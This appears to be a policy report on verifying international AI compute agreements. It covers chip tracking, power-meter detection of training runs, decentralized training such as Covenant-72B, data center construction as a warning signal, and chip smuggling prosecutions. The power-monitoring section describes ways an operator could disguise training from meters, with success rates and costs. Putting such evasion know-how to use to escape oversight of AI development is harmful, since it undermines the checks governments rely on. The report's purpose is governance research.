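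Under their plan, each government would declare its existing chips. Inspectors would visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. They would also track new chips from the factory. Later chips might report their locations by exchanging messages with servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. For this to work, each chip needs a secret digital key that its owner can't extract, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough.

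Baker and colleagues also trust tracking chips more than searching for buildings. They would have inspectors check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction. They would use satellite images, visits to suspected sites and data center suppliers' records only as supplements, because a determined government could get around any of these even if inspectors used them well. The supplements can still help, since a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips and each additional supplier might notice something.

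Their plan has six layers of verification, each meant to be able to expose a violation on its own. Three use technology: security features built into the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like electricity use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Training a large model has involved many people who might talk. The papers describing the models list 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and those lists probably leave out data center builders and suppliers' staff.

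Governments could set up whistleblower programs and interviews sooner than most of the technical layers, and these would work even if a cluster were too small to see from above. Baker and colleagues are unsure how reliable they would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Fewer people are likely to know as AI takes over more of the engineering.

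The disagreement over whether to track chips or monitor data centers is smaller than it appears. Scher and Thiergart titled an appendix to their report "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers", but they end it by recommending that governments monitor both. They also think that monitoring data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where the suspect is a company rather than a state. The harder problem with tracking chips is the stock that companies bought before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors could follow every new chip, they would still need to search for hidden data centers, but only once, when the agreement started. That would be a great improvement, but the search would cover more than 20 million H100-equivalents, some of which have already changed hands illegally.

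### Detecting training at a declared site

Suppose a government has declared a data center and says its chips only run finished models. Inspectors could ask for the chips' own records, but they would be trusting hardware the government controls. A power meter on the supply cable avoids this problem, because the inspectors can own it and seal it against tampering.

Until recently, no one knew how well a power meter could detect AI training. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that it would probably be difficult to tell training from other work by its power use if a state was trying to disguise it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) considered power monitoring ready for coarse detection, but noted that no published study had measured its false alarm rate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) has since measured that rate in simulation.

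The method relies on a rhythm in the power use of large training runs. The chips compute at the same time and draw a lot of power, then exchange results and draw about 30 percent less. The cycle repeats roughly once a second. Because the power use of thousands of chips rises and falls together, the rhythm should be visible in the power supply of the whole building. A chatbot service has no steady rhythm because requests arrive and finish at irregular times.

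The rhythm of a real training run drifts, however. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheated processor or a congested network link can slow the whole run for hours. A test that looks for a peak at one frequency found 98 percent of simulated runs with a steady rhythm but only 23 percent when the rhythm drifted moderately. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. They divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measure how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. A computer then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

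score = (total contrast along the path − total change in frequency) ÷ number of frames

Contrast is the logarithm of the power at a frequency relative to the median in that frame, and the method measures changes in frequency in steps of a sixteenth of a hertz. The path can follow a rhythm that drifts slowly. Random noise scores badly because the path would have to keep jumping to stay on the strongest frequency. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm at a score that only 1 percent of simulated data centers without a large training run would exceed. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs, even with the largest drift they tried. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

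Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight ways an operator might try to defeat the method. Most had very little effect. The strongest hid the training in 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a training run lasts weeks, and an inspector can combine evidence from many observations. Each observation multiplies a running total by 1 ÷ (2√*p*), where *p* is roughly the share of observations without a large training run that score at least as high. An observation with a *p* of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, while a typical one from an innocent site, with a *p* of 0.5, reduces it by about 30 percent. The alarm goes off when the total passes 1,000, so five consecutive observations with a *p* of 0.01 are enough. In theory, this keeps the chance of a false alarm to about one in a thousand, however long the inspector watches.

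When simulated runs used the strongest evasion, this test caught 44 percent of them within an hour and 87 percent within a day. Watching for longer would add little, because nearly all of the remaining 13 percent gave a signal too weak for evidence ever to accumulate. A government willing to accept a high risk of discovery would therefore have some chance of escaping this particular meter.

Concealing the training would also take more compute. In small experiments, the strongest evasion required 93 percent more compute to train an equally good model, or 81 percent more after careful tuning. At 93 percent, a run that takes 100,000 chips 29 days would take them about 56. Another evasion required 267 percent more compute and was less effective, because the test caught every run within six hours. These percentages come from a model with 30 million parameters trained on a single chip, and no one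 knows whether they would be similar for a model thousands of times larger.

The detection rates are also less certain than they look, because every power reading came from a simulation. The simulated training follows published measurements of real data centers, but Kimpson and colleagues had to devise their own simulation of the power used to run finished models and haven't checked it against measurements. If the power use of real chatbot services has a steadier rhythm than in the simulation, false alarms will be more common. The method also applies only to training in which the chips work in step.

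Even a correct reading shows only that something in the building has a rhythm like that of training. Some legitimate work does too, including large batches of model evaluations, so an alarm would justify an inspection but not prove a violation. An agreement might also permit training below a certain size. The meter would detect those runs too, so inspectors would need other evidence to learn how large a run was.

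## Covenant-72B and training spread across many sites

The estimates of what a government could hide mostly assumed that frontier-scale training needs a large cluster in one place. If a developer could split a run among many small sites connected over the internet, no site would need the cooling towers and power supply that outsiders use to find a data center. In March 2026 the company Covenant AI released Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that scattered participants had trained this way on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, call this the largest training run yet by separate participants working over the internet.

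### Why training normally needs fast links

In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different parts of the same batch of text. Each group calculates how to change every parameter to reduce the model's errors on its part. The groups then apply the average of these changes, so they all start the next batch with identical copies. The chips may update each other several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

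A set of changes has one number for every parameter, so for a model with 72 billion parameters, at 32 bits per number, one set is 288 gigabytes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 60 megabits per second as a typical upload speed for a home connection. At that speed, sending one set would take almost eleven hours. In the Covenant-72B run, a group of eight chips took about 40 seconds to compute one. Over home connections, the chips would therefore have spent nearly all their time waiting.

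### Training apart and averaging

Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way around this problem in 2023. In their method, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each group trains alone for many steps and then shares only the net change in its copy of the model. According to Epoch AI, the groups could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in performance.

Covenant AI used a later variant that also compresses what the groups send. Each participant, or peer, had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and began each round with the same copy of the model. It trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then calculated how much each parameter had changed. It divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 and kept only the 64 largest in each block. It rounded each of these to 2 bits and added 12 bits to mark its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072,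 a reduction of about 146 times. Because the peers also communicated only once every 30 steps, they sent about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training.

The peer kept a record of what it had left out and added 95 percent of it to the next round's changes, so a small change that persisted would eventually get through. Every peer then downloaded the others' compressed summaries and made the same update:

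new shared model = old shared model + rate × average of the summaries

The rate was 1 for most of the run. The developers lowered it to 0.65 late in training, when the model had almost stopped improving.

Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging the summaries took an average of 70 seconds per round, so the chips were computing about 94.5 percent of the time. They also report that each node downloaded at no more than 500 megabits per second and uploaded at no more than 110. But by their other figures a summary was about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would have taken a peer ten minutes. The limits may apply to each of a peer's eight chips, which would roughly account for the 70 seconds. Each peer could then download at about 4 gigabits per second, which is slow for a data center but much faster than most home connections.

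Anyone with the hardware could join. A program called Gauntlet tested whether a peer's summary reduced the model's errors on a sample of text, and peers earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network. To catch peers that copied others' work, Gauntlet also checked whether each summary reduced errors more on the text assigned to that peer than on other text. Each round used summaries from at most 20 peers, with an average of 17. At least 70 peers took part at some point.

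This arrangement also makes exclusion harder, because no single owner could have ended the run by unplugging its chips. But the run still had central points, since every peer uploaded its summaries to storage run by one company, Cloudflare, and Gauntlet chose which summaries to use. A government that wanted to stop the run could have targeted these points, at least until the participants found a replacement.

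### How large the run was

By the usual formula, the run took:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Covenant-72B's training compute was about one two-hundredth of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law on frontier models, and one eightieth of that used for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B. The gap to the frontier has probably widened since. At 40 percent utilization, the chips at Colossus 2 could perform nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a hundred days, eight thousand times what Covenant-72B used. Projects well short of the frontier also use more compute than Covenant-72B did. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes an openly developed model that finished training on 18 trillion tokens in November 2026. It has 23 billion active parameters, so its training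 took about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B's.

Covenant-72B was also small enough to run at a single site without being noticed. It used twenty peers with eight chips each, or 160 chips. Similar chips at Colossus 2 draw about 1.9 kilowatts each, including their servers, so the whole run needed about 300 kilowatts. Outsiders have trouble finding sites below about 10 megawatts. The run is evidence that the training method works at this scale, but not that anyone has used it to evade a search that would otherwise have succeeded.

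### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in ordinary clusters, Meta's Llama 2 70B and LLM360's K2. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on the tests they used, before any chatbot training.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
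| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B did slightly better than both on MMLU and somewhat worse on four of the other tests, using the least compute of the three. It did far better than earlier models trained over the internet. Two of those models scored 32.7 and 24.2 percent on MMLU, where guessing gets 25 percent.

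The comparison is less favorable than it looks, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and developers have since learned to choose better training data. Covenant AI also finished training with 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text, including instructions, code and mathematics. Better data could therefore be offsetting a loss in performance from the training method. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, compares Covenant-72B to a standard model of 2023 or 2024.

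### What scattering costs

When groups train separately, their copies of the model gradually diverge because each group adjusts its copy to its own share of the data. Some of their progress then cancels out when they average the changes. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 groups would need about six times the compute of an ordinary one, though this extrapolates far beyond the experiments.

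By the same rule, Covenant-72B's 17 groups would have wasted about 40 percent of their compute. The true loss may be smaller, because in small experiments Lidin and colleagues' method did better on some tests than ordinary training on the same data. Measuring the loss would require training a second 72-billion-parameter model on Covenant-72B's data in a single cluster, which nobody has done.

Memory is another limit, since every peer has to hold the whole model. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz puts the cost of renting eight B200s at about $50 an hour and argues that this excludes almost everyone. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, splits the model among the participants, so each needs only one older chip, but they then have to exchange data within every training step. In a test with a 100-billion-parameter model, the chips trained at about 65 percent of the speed they would have reached in one data center.

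This overhead favors a few large groups over many small ones. Thousands of linked home computers therefore probably threaten detectability less than a handful of sites, each slightly too small for outsiders to notice.

### Whether scattered training will catch up

Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralized runs have grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training has recently grown about 5-fold a year. If both rates held, decentralized training would catch up in five or six years. Epoch AI thinks the methods could already work at frontier scale but doubts that the people using them will assemble enough chips this decade.

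It looked at two earlier networks to estimate how many chips a decentralized training network might assemble. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, around half the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about 30 billion dollars, enough to pay for a gigawatt AI data center, which could complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's network grew that large because mining is profitable. Companies that can afford frontier-scale training have little reason to do it over the internet when their own data centers are more efficient, so a training network of that size would need another source of money.

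Recent growth has also been slower than the long-run rate. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet in late 2024, took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B took eight times as much about 15 months later, or roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but later projects have not reversed the slowdown. Cruz's 100-billion-parameter model is larger than Covenant-72B, but Macrocosmos stopped the test after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, about a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with 176 billion parameters on four machines. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan for a much larger run on the part of Bittensor where Covenant-72B was trained, but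 a model later produced there, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, has only 10 billion parameters. Covenant-72B still seems to be the largest finished run of its kind.

Training spread across many sites can weaken compute governance even if it doesn't produce frontier models. Epoch AI points out that a rule that depends on finding large data centers can't be enforced on models small enough to train without one. As distributed training runs grow, larger models can be trained beyond the reach of such a rule.

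### Joining a company's own data centers

Large AI developers spread out their training for different reasons than community projects that train over the internet, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats the two separately. A company may be unable to get enough power at one site, or may want to use chips it already has at several, but it isn't trying to hide them.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through an example with 10 gigawatts of chips at 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. The sites would form a ring joined by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. They would process each batch in about five seconds and then average their changes to the model, as in ordinary training. Light crosses the network in 24 milliseconds, and with enough fiber the whole exchange would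 take less than a quarter of a second, so training would take at most 5 percent longer. The network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers. The cluster could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about a hundred times the size of Grok 4's, in a hundred days.

Companies have already spread training across sites on a smaller scale. According to Lockwood, Google used *multicluster training* to train its Gemini model across several sites. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, at more than 96 percent of the speed it got in a single data center. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get enough power, because a network of sites has more parts that can fail and needs permits from more governments.

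Google DeepMind has since shown that a company may not need dedicated fiber. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In the company's tests, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4 percent with ordinary training. In a simulated run across eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

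The method is mainly meant to keep training going when chips fail. Each group of chips sends pieces of its model to a central program, which merges them once enough groups have sent theirs, without waiting for the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year. With eight groups, the chips spend 88 percent of their time on useful work. Google DeepMind's announcement compares this with 27 percent for ordinary training, but the paper also gives 58 percent for ordinary training that can continue with fewer chips, which is a fairer comparison. Either way, large developers have commercial reasons to improve low-communication training, and anyone who wants to spread a run across many sites for other reasons can use what they publish.

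Spreading training across many sites does not hide the data centers. Even the smallest site in Epoch AI's example would draw 300 megawatts, more than Huawei's campus at Horinger. But outsiders could no longer estimate the largest possible training run from the size of a single site. They would have to add up all the sites a developer can use, and if those sites communicate over existing links, there may be no new fiber to show which ones are working together.

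### Tracking chips when buildings are too small to find

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from a simulation that training scattered across many sites could exceed the compute thresholds in existing laws, at a cost that rises steeply with scale. The usual reply is that regulators should track chips, as proposals for verifying international agreements already recommend. Scattering the chips doesn't reduce the number a developer needs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days takes about 29,000 H100s in one cluster, and any efficiency lost to scattering raises that number. An inspector who could follow chips from the factory would notice that someone had acquired tens of thousands of them, even if no single building held enough to stand out. Rahman also recommends chip tracking, along with cluster registration and whistleblower protections.

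## How long data centers and chips take, and the warning this gives

Building a large cluster takes time, and outsiders can see some of the work in progress. A site's warning time is the gap between the first sign an outsider could observe and the first large training run there. A government that learns of a cluster a year in advance can negotiate, inspect or hold back supplies, all of which are much harder once training is finished.

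### Abilene, from approval to training

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has an unusually full public record, starting in December 2021, when local governments approved a campus on about 800 acres for Lancium, an energy technology company. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021) describes a site that would start at 200 megawatts and could grow to more than a gigawatt. It mentions Bitcoin mining but not AI, so it gave no warning of a large training run.

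Builders began clearing land for the first two AI buildings at the end of May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. In June, the Development Corporation of Abilene (2024) announced an expansion of the campus, still without mentioning AI. The purpose became public on July 18, when Crusoe (2024), the company building the data center, announced a 200-megawatt AI site with plans to expand to 1.2 gigawatts. The user's identity took longer to become public, and in November the Development Corporation's *Lancium’s Clean Campus through Crusoe’s 998,000 Square Foot Data Center Project* (2024) mentioned only a "Fortune 100 tenant".

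| Date | Event | Months after land clearing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Local governments approve the campus | −29 |
| May 2024 | Land clearing begins | 0 |
| July 2024 | Crusoe announces an AI data center | 2 |
| January 2025 | Application for a 360.5-megawatt gas plant | 7 |
| June 2025 | First racks of Nvidia chips arrive | 12 |
| September 2025 | First building in use | 16 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI says it is training a leading model there | 21 |
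| September 2026 | Six of eight buildings delivered | 27 |
| November 2026 | Last two buildings in use (estimate) | 29 |

Glenn K. Lockwood gives the date of the gas plant application. Crusoe (2025) reports that Oracle, which owns the chips, began delivering them in June 2025, and that the campus was running early training and inference by the end of September. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "training right now on the first site in Abilene" (quoted on the web page *GPT 6*). Six weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* says the company trained the model at Abilene. Some stages of the training may have taken place elsewhere.

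The first large run therefore began 16 to 21 months after land clearing. Crusoe's announcement, the first clear sign that the site was for AI, gave 14 to 20 months' warning of the run.

A government hiding an AI data center would not announce it, and the cooling equipment that makes such a site recognizable in images is installed late. According to Epoch AI, the first building at Abilene had its chillers by late June 2025, three months before it was in use. The third building had some of its chillers about eight months before use. The sixth had none in late March 2026, and Oracle had delivered it by September 10. Images alone would have given a clear warning of perhaps three to eight months.

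Permits can give earlier warning. A December 2025 filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation describes another data center building at Abilene, with construction due to run from April 2026 to June 2027, so the planned completion date was public 18 months ahead. These dates are only plans, and although the second building seems to have opened on the date in its filing, the fourth was still not fully in use after its date had passed.

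### Build times at other sites

In November 2025 Epoch AI reported that the large American sites it tracked would take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of total power, including power for cooling and other equipment. Some would take two years or less (Epoch AI, 2025). These times relied heavily on forecasts, because Epoch did not expect the first of five sites to reach a gigawatt until January 2026.

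The table compares those forecasts with what happened. The right-hand column combines Epoch AI's later estimates of IT power with its usual allowance of 20 to 40 percent for everything else.

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2026 | April to June 2026 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | March 2026 (borderline) | Not reached by November 2026 |
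| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | May 2026 | Not reached by November 2026 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | July 2026 | About November 2026 |

All five were late. Colossus 2, which xAI had planned to bring to a gigawatt in 12 months, took up to 16, and Abilene took about 29. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports an even more optimistic forecast from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which thought in the autumn of 2025 that Colossus 2 could have a gigawatt within the quarter. Delays like these give outsiders more warning than company schedules suggest.

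The dates are approximate. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building comes into use 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't there. Some companies also call a site operational when it is drawing power, while others mean that the chips are running.

### How xAI built Colossus 1 in four months

Colossus 1 gave far less warning. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says the company was told the data center would take 24 months and built it in 122 days. Epoch AI's record of the site supports this. It starts on April 24, 2024, with a new road beside a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, and shows 100,000 H100s there by September 2, 131 days later. At 40 percent utilization, those chips could have finished a 10²⁶ FLOP training run by early October, little more than five months after the first visible work.

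The old factory saved xAI the time needed to clear land and put up a shell, but the company needed 139 megawatts of IT power before the utility could supply it all. It brought in mobile generators, which began arriving in June 2024, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. A second substation was almost connected in March 2025, and workers were still building a third that autumn. A gas turbine permit for the site dates from July 2025, ten months after the chips were in place, so an outsider relying on that permit would have had no advance warning.

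Growth after the first phase was slower. xAI says it doubled the site to 200,000 chips in another 92 days, but its own timeline shows the site reaching full size 276 days after groundbreaking, about two months longer than the two construction times combined.

The company used the same approach at Colossus 2. It bought a million-square-foot warehouse in March 2025 and had the first 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors running there by October. It put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, which Epoch AI thinks it may have done to get approval faster.

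Other companies have also shortened construction. Meta's Prometheus began as an ordinary data center in 2017, and Meta turned it toward frontier AI only in early 2025, according to GlobeSt, a real estate news site. Meta also put chips in large tents there. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* reports that Meta expected to complete five of these tents within a year, and that satellite images already showed all five standing.

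Abilene also had a head start, because Lancium had built a 200-megawatt substation there in 2022. After an expansion in 2024, the substation could power the first two buildings. Sites with a power supply and an empty building are therefore worth watching even if nobody has yet proposed to put AI chips in them. But there are many such sites, and most will never hold a cluster.

### Power equipment, chips and chip plants

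Developers go to this trouble because an ordinary power connection takes longer to get than a data center takes to build. Most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver large transformers, according to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*, and a new 100-megawatt connection in Northern Virginia takes an average of seven years. The article on Meta's tents says that the backlog for gas turbines extends into the early 2030s and that a transmission line takes about a decade. In central Ohio, the local utility paused new connections partly because data centers take less time to build than the power infrastructure they need.

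A developer that accepts the normal wait gives a lot of warning. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* announced a site in Georgia with a contract for 3.2 gigawatts from the local utility, to be delivered in stages between 2028 and 2032. The first power will therefore arrive at least 17 months after the announcement, and the last could arrive six years after it.

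These waits apply to new equipment, so a developer can avoid them by renting turbines that someone else ordered years ago, as xAI did, or by taking over a site that already has a connection. But rented turbines are easy to see, and a few suppliers provide many of them. Cleanview reports that xAI accounted for about two-thirds of the order book of one rental company, Solaris. A regulator that asked turbine companies about their large customers might therefore learn of a site before the chips arrived.

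Chips arrive near the end of a data center's construction. At Abilene, the first racks arrived in June 2025 and the first building was in use by the end of September, which fits the three-month gap between sale and use in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Construction would therefore reveal a new cluster earlier than sales records would.

Plants that make chips take longer to build than the data centers that use them. TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020. It told investors in January 2025 that volume production there had started in the previous quarter, more than four years after the announcement. Expanding memory production can be faster. The South Korean company SK hynix said in April 2024 that it would start building a new memory plant that month and finish it in November 2025. A rival trying to build its own supply of AI chips would need several kinds of plant, so it would have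 to wait for the slowest one. But observers can tell from a new plant only that more chips are coming, not who will buy them or what for.

### A forecast of the largest site

If construction gives useful warning, outsiders should be able to predict a year ahead which sites will be the largest. Epoch AI made such a prediction on June 11, 2026. The largest site's compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, but Epoch expected a pause. It predicted that Colossus 2 would reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents that summer and that no site would have meaningfully more until the second half of 2027. It then expected Google's Goodnight site to reach 2 million in October 2027, a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach 3.5 million in November, and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028.

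The pause didn't last. By the end of November 2026, Colossus 2 had about 1.48 million H100-equivalents, a third more than in June. The prediction still held literally, since no other site had passed Colossus 2. Abilene was closest, with about 1.02 million. But the June chart was wrong within six months if read as a limit on how much compute a single site would have by the end of the year. Extending the 3.3-fold trend would have given about 1.45 million for the end of November, and Epoch's forecast from November 2025 had been 1.4 million.

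Evidence of the expansion appeared almost at once, in Epoch AI's entry for June 15, which describes a third building at Colossus 2 with its roof half finished. By August, Epoch had added the building to its projections and expected the site to reach 1.82 million by February 2027. The images gave several months' warning. The June forecast failed because Epoch had not yet counted the expansion, though it was already watching the site.

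Under Epoch's 150-day rule, builders would normally have to finish another site's roofs by about the beginning of February 2027 for it to overtake Colossus 2 before July. The site's cooling equipment would also be easy to see. Epoch expects its compute estimates for the largest sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80 percent of the time, so a site would need about 1.45 million H100-equivalents to be clearly above the June figure. At Colossus 2's efficiency, those chips would need 1.2 gigawatts of IT power. In September 2025, Colossus 2 had 121 chillers that could support 200 megawatts, so 1.2 gigawatts would take more than 700 of the same kind. The site would have to be even larger to pass Colossus 2 at its present size.

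As chips improve, the same amount of compute needs less visible equipment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents at that site in late 2028. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the site at 1,750 megawatts, so each megawatt would support about two and a half times as much compute as at Colossus 2. With such chips, 1.45 million H100-equivalents would need only about 500 megawatts.

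An owner could also replace old chips in a building that already has power and cooling. In November 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site had 1,037 megawatts of IT power and chips equivalent to 818,000 H100s. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the same power would support the equivalent of 1.2 million. Satellite images might show little besides the trucks delivering the new chips, so outsiders would have to learn of the change from chip sales or the company.

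Epoch AI expects schedules to slip more often than they speed up. The Cedar Rapids site may be an example. The June projection put it at almost a million H100-equivalents by mid-November 2026, but it was not among the five largest sites in Epoch's ranking that month, where the fifth-largest had 637,000.

### Projects that change or stop

Some early signs of new data centers lead to nothing, and some projects are delayed. GlobeSt describes developers who request power for "phantom data centers" they have no firm plans to build, and an Ohio planning commission that put off a decision on a proposed Amazon site. Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in January 2025. In November 2025 Epoch expected the whole campus to be in use by September 2027, but a year later it had moved that estimate to the second quarter of 2028.

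Projects also change as their financing changes. In August 2026 Nvidia restructured its guarantee for a planned 8-gigawatt OpenAI campus in Ohio. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, reports that the new arrangement backs a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts. A government that assumed every announced cluster would be built would have overestimated future capacity.

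Financing could matter more from now on. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would make them more dependent on lenders and investors. In August it judged from Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. AI stocks then fell sharply in the autumn. Colossus 2 still grew in November, but a site that far along already has most of its funding. Any effect of the drop would appear first in projects that have not broken ground, which give the longest warning.

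### Chips that are already running

Construction gives no warning of a training run that uses chips already in place. An owner can move chips from inference to training without changing anything outside the building. A tenth of the compute at Colossus 2 could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about a month.

A data center can change users almost as quickly. When Anthropic announced its deal for Colossus 1 on May 6, 2026, it expected access within the month. If a developer can rent a whole data center, the warning time may be only a few weeks, and outsiders get that warning only if someone announces the deal. As the number of existing data centers grows, more training can start this way, so monitoring construction covers a smaller share of what developers could do.

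Where a new site is necessary, how useful the warning is depends on how fast a government can act. The Memphis turbine permit came ten months after Colossus 1 had its first 100,000 chips, so a regulator working at that speed would have been too late there. At Abilene, ten months would have been within the warning time. A government that controls the supply of chips can act later than one that has to stop construction, because the chips arrive last. Abilene had no AI chips for a year after land clearing began, and withholding them would have left OpenAI with empty buildings.

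## Keeping Nvidia chips from Chinese firms: smuggling, licensed sales and rental

A government that withholds chips from a buyer also has to keep the buyer from getting them some other way. The United States has been trying to keep AI chips, most of them Nvidia's, from China since October 2022, and in 2023 it extended the ban to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. This is the largest attempt so far to exclude a country's firms from AI compute.

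American officials have to work through whoever holds the chips. They can require Nvidia or a reseller to get a license before a sale, and customs officers and investigators can seize chips in transit. If a chip ends up in a data center outside China, officials can try to make the owner turn away Chinese customers. The United States began to require this only in November 2026. Until then, a Chinese firm could legally rent the same chips it was barred from buying.

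### The prosecutions

Between November 2025 and October 2026, the US Justice Department announced a series of cases about Nvidia chips bound for China. In most of them, prosecutors describe a buyer that looked legitimate, false paperwork, and shipment through a third country, usually in Southeast Asia.

The Florida case, described in the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), was small. Prosecutors charged four people with using Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a real estate deal, as a front for buying chips. They allege that 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips (about 130 H100-equivalents) reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

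In the Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* puts the value of the H100s and H200s at $160 million or more, but this includes chips that Hsu and others only tried to export. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*.

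The largest case involves the American server maker Supermicro, which is not a defendant. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China in about three weeks in spring 2025. They have not said publicly how much of the rest went there.

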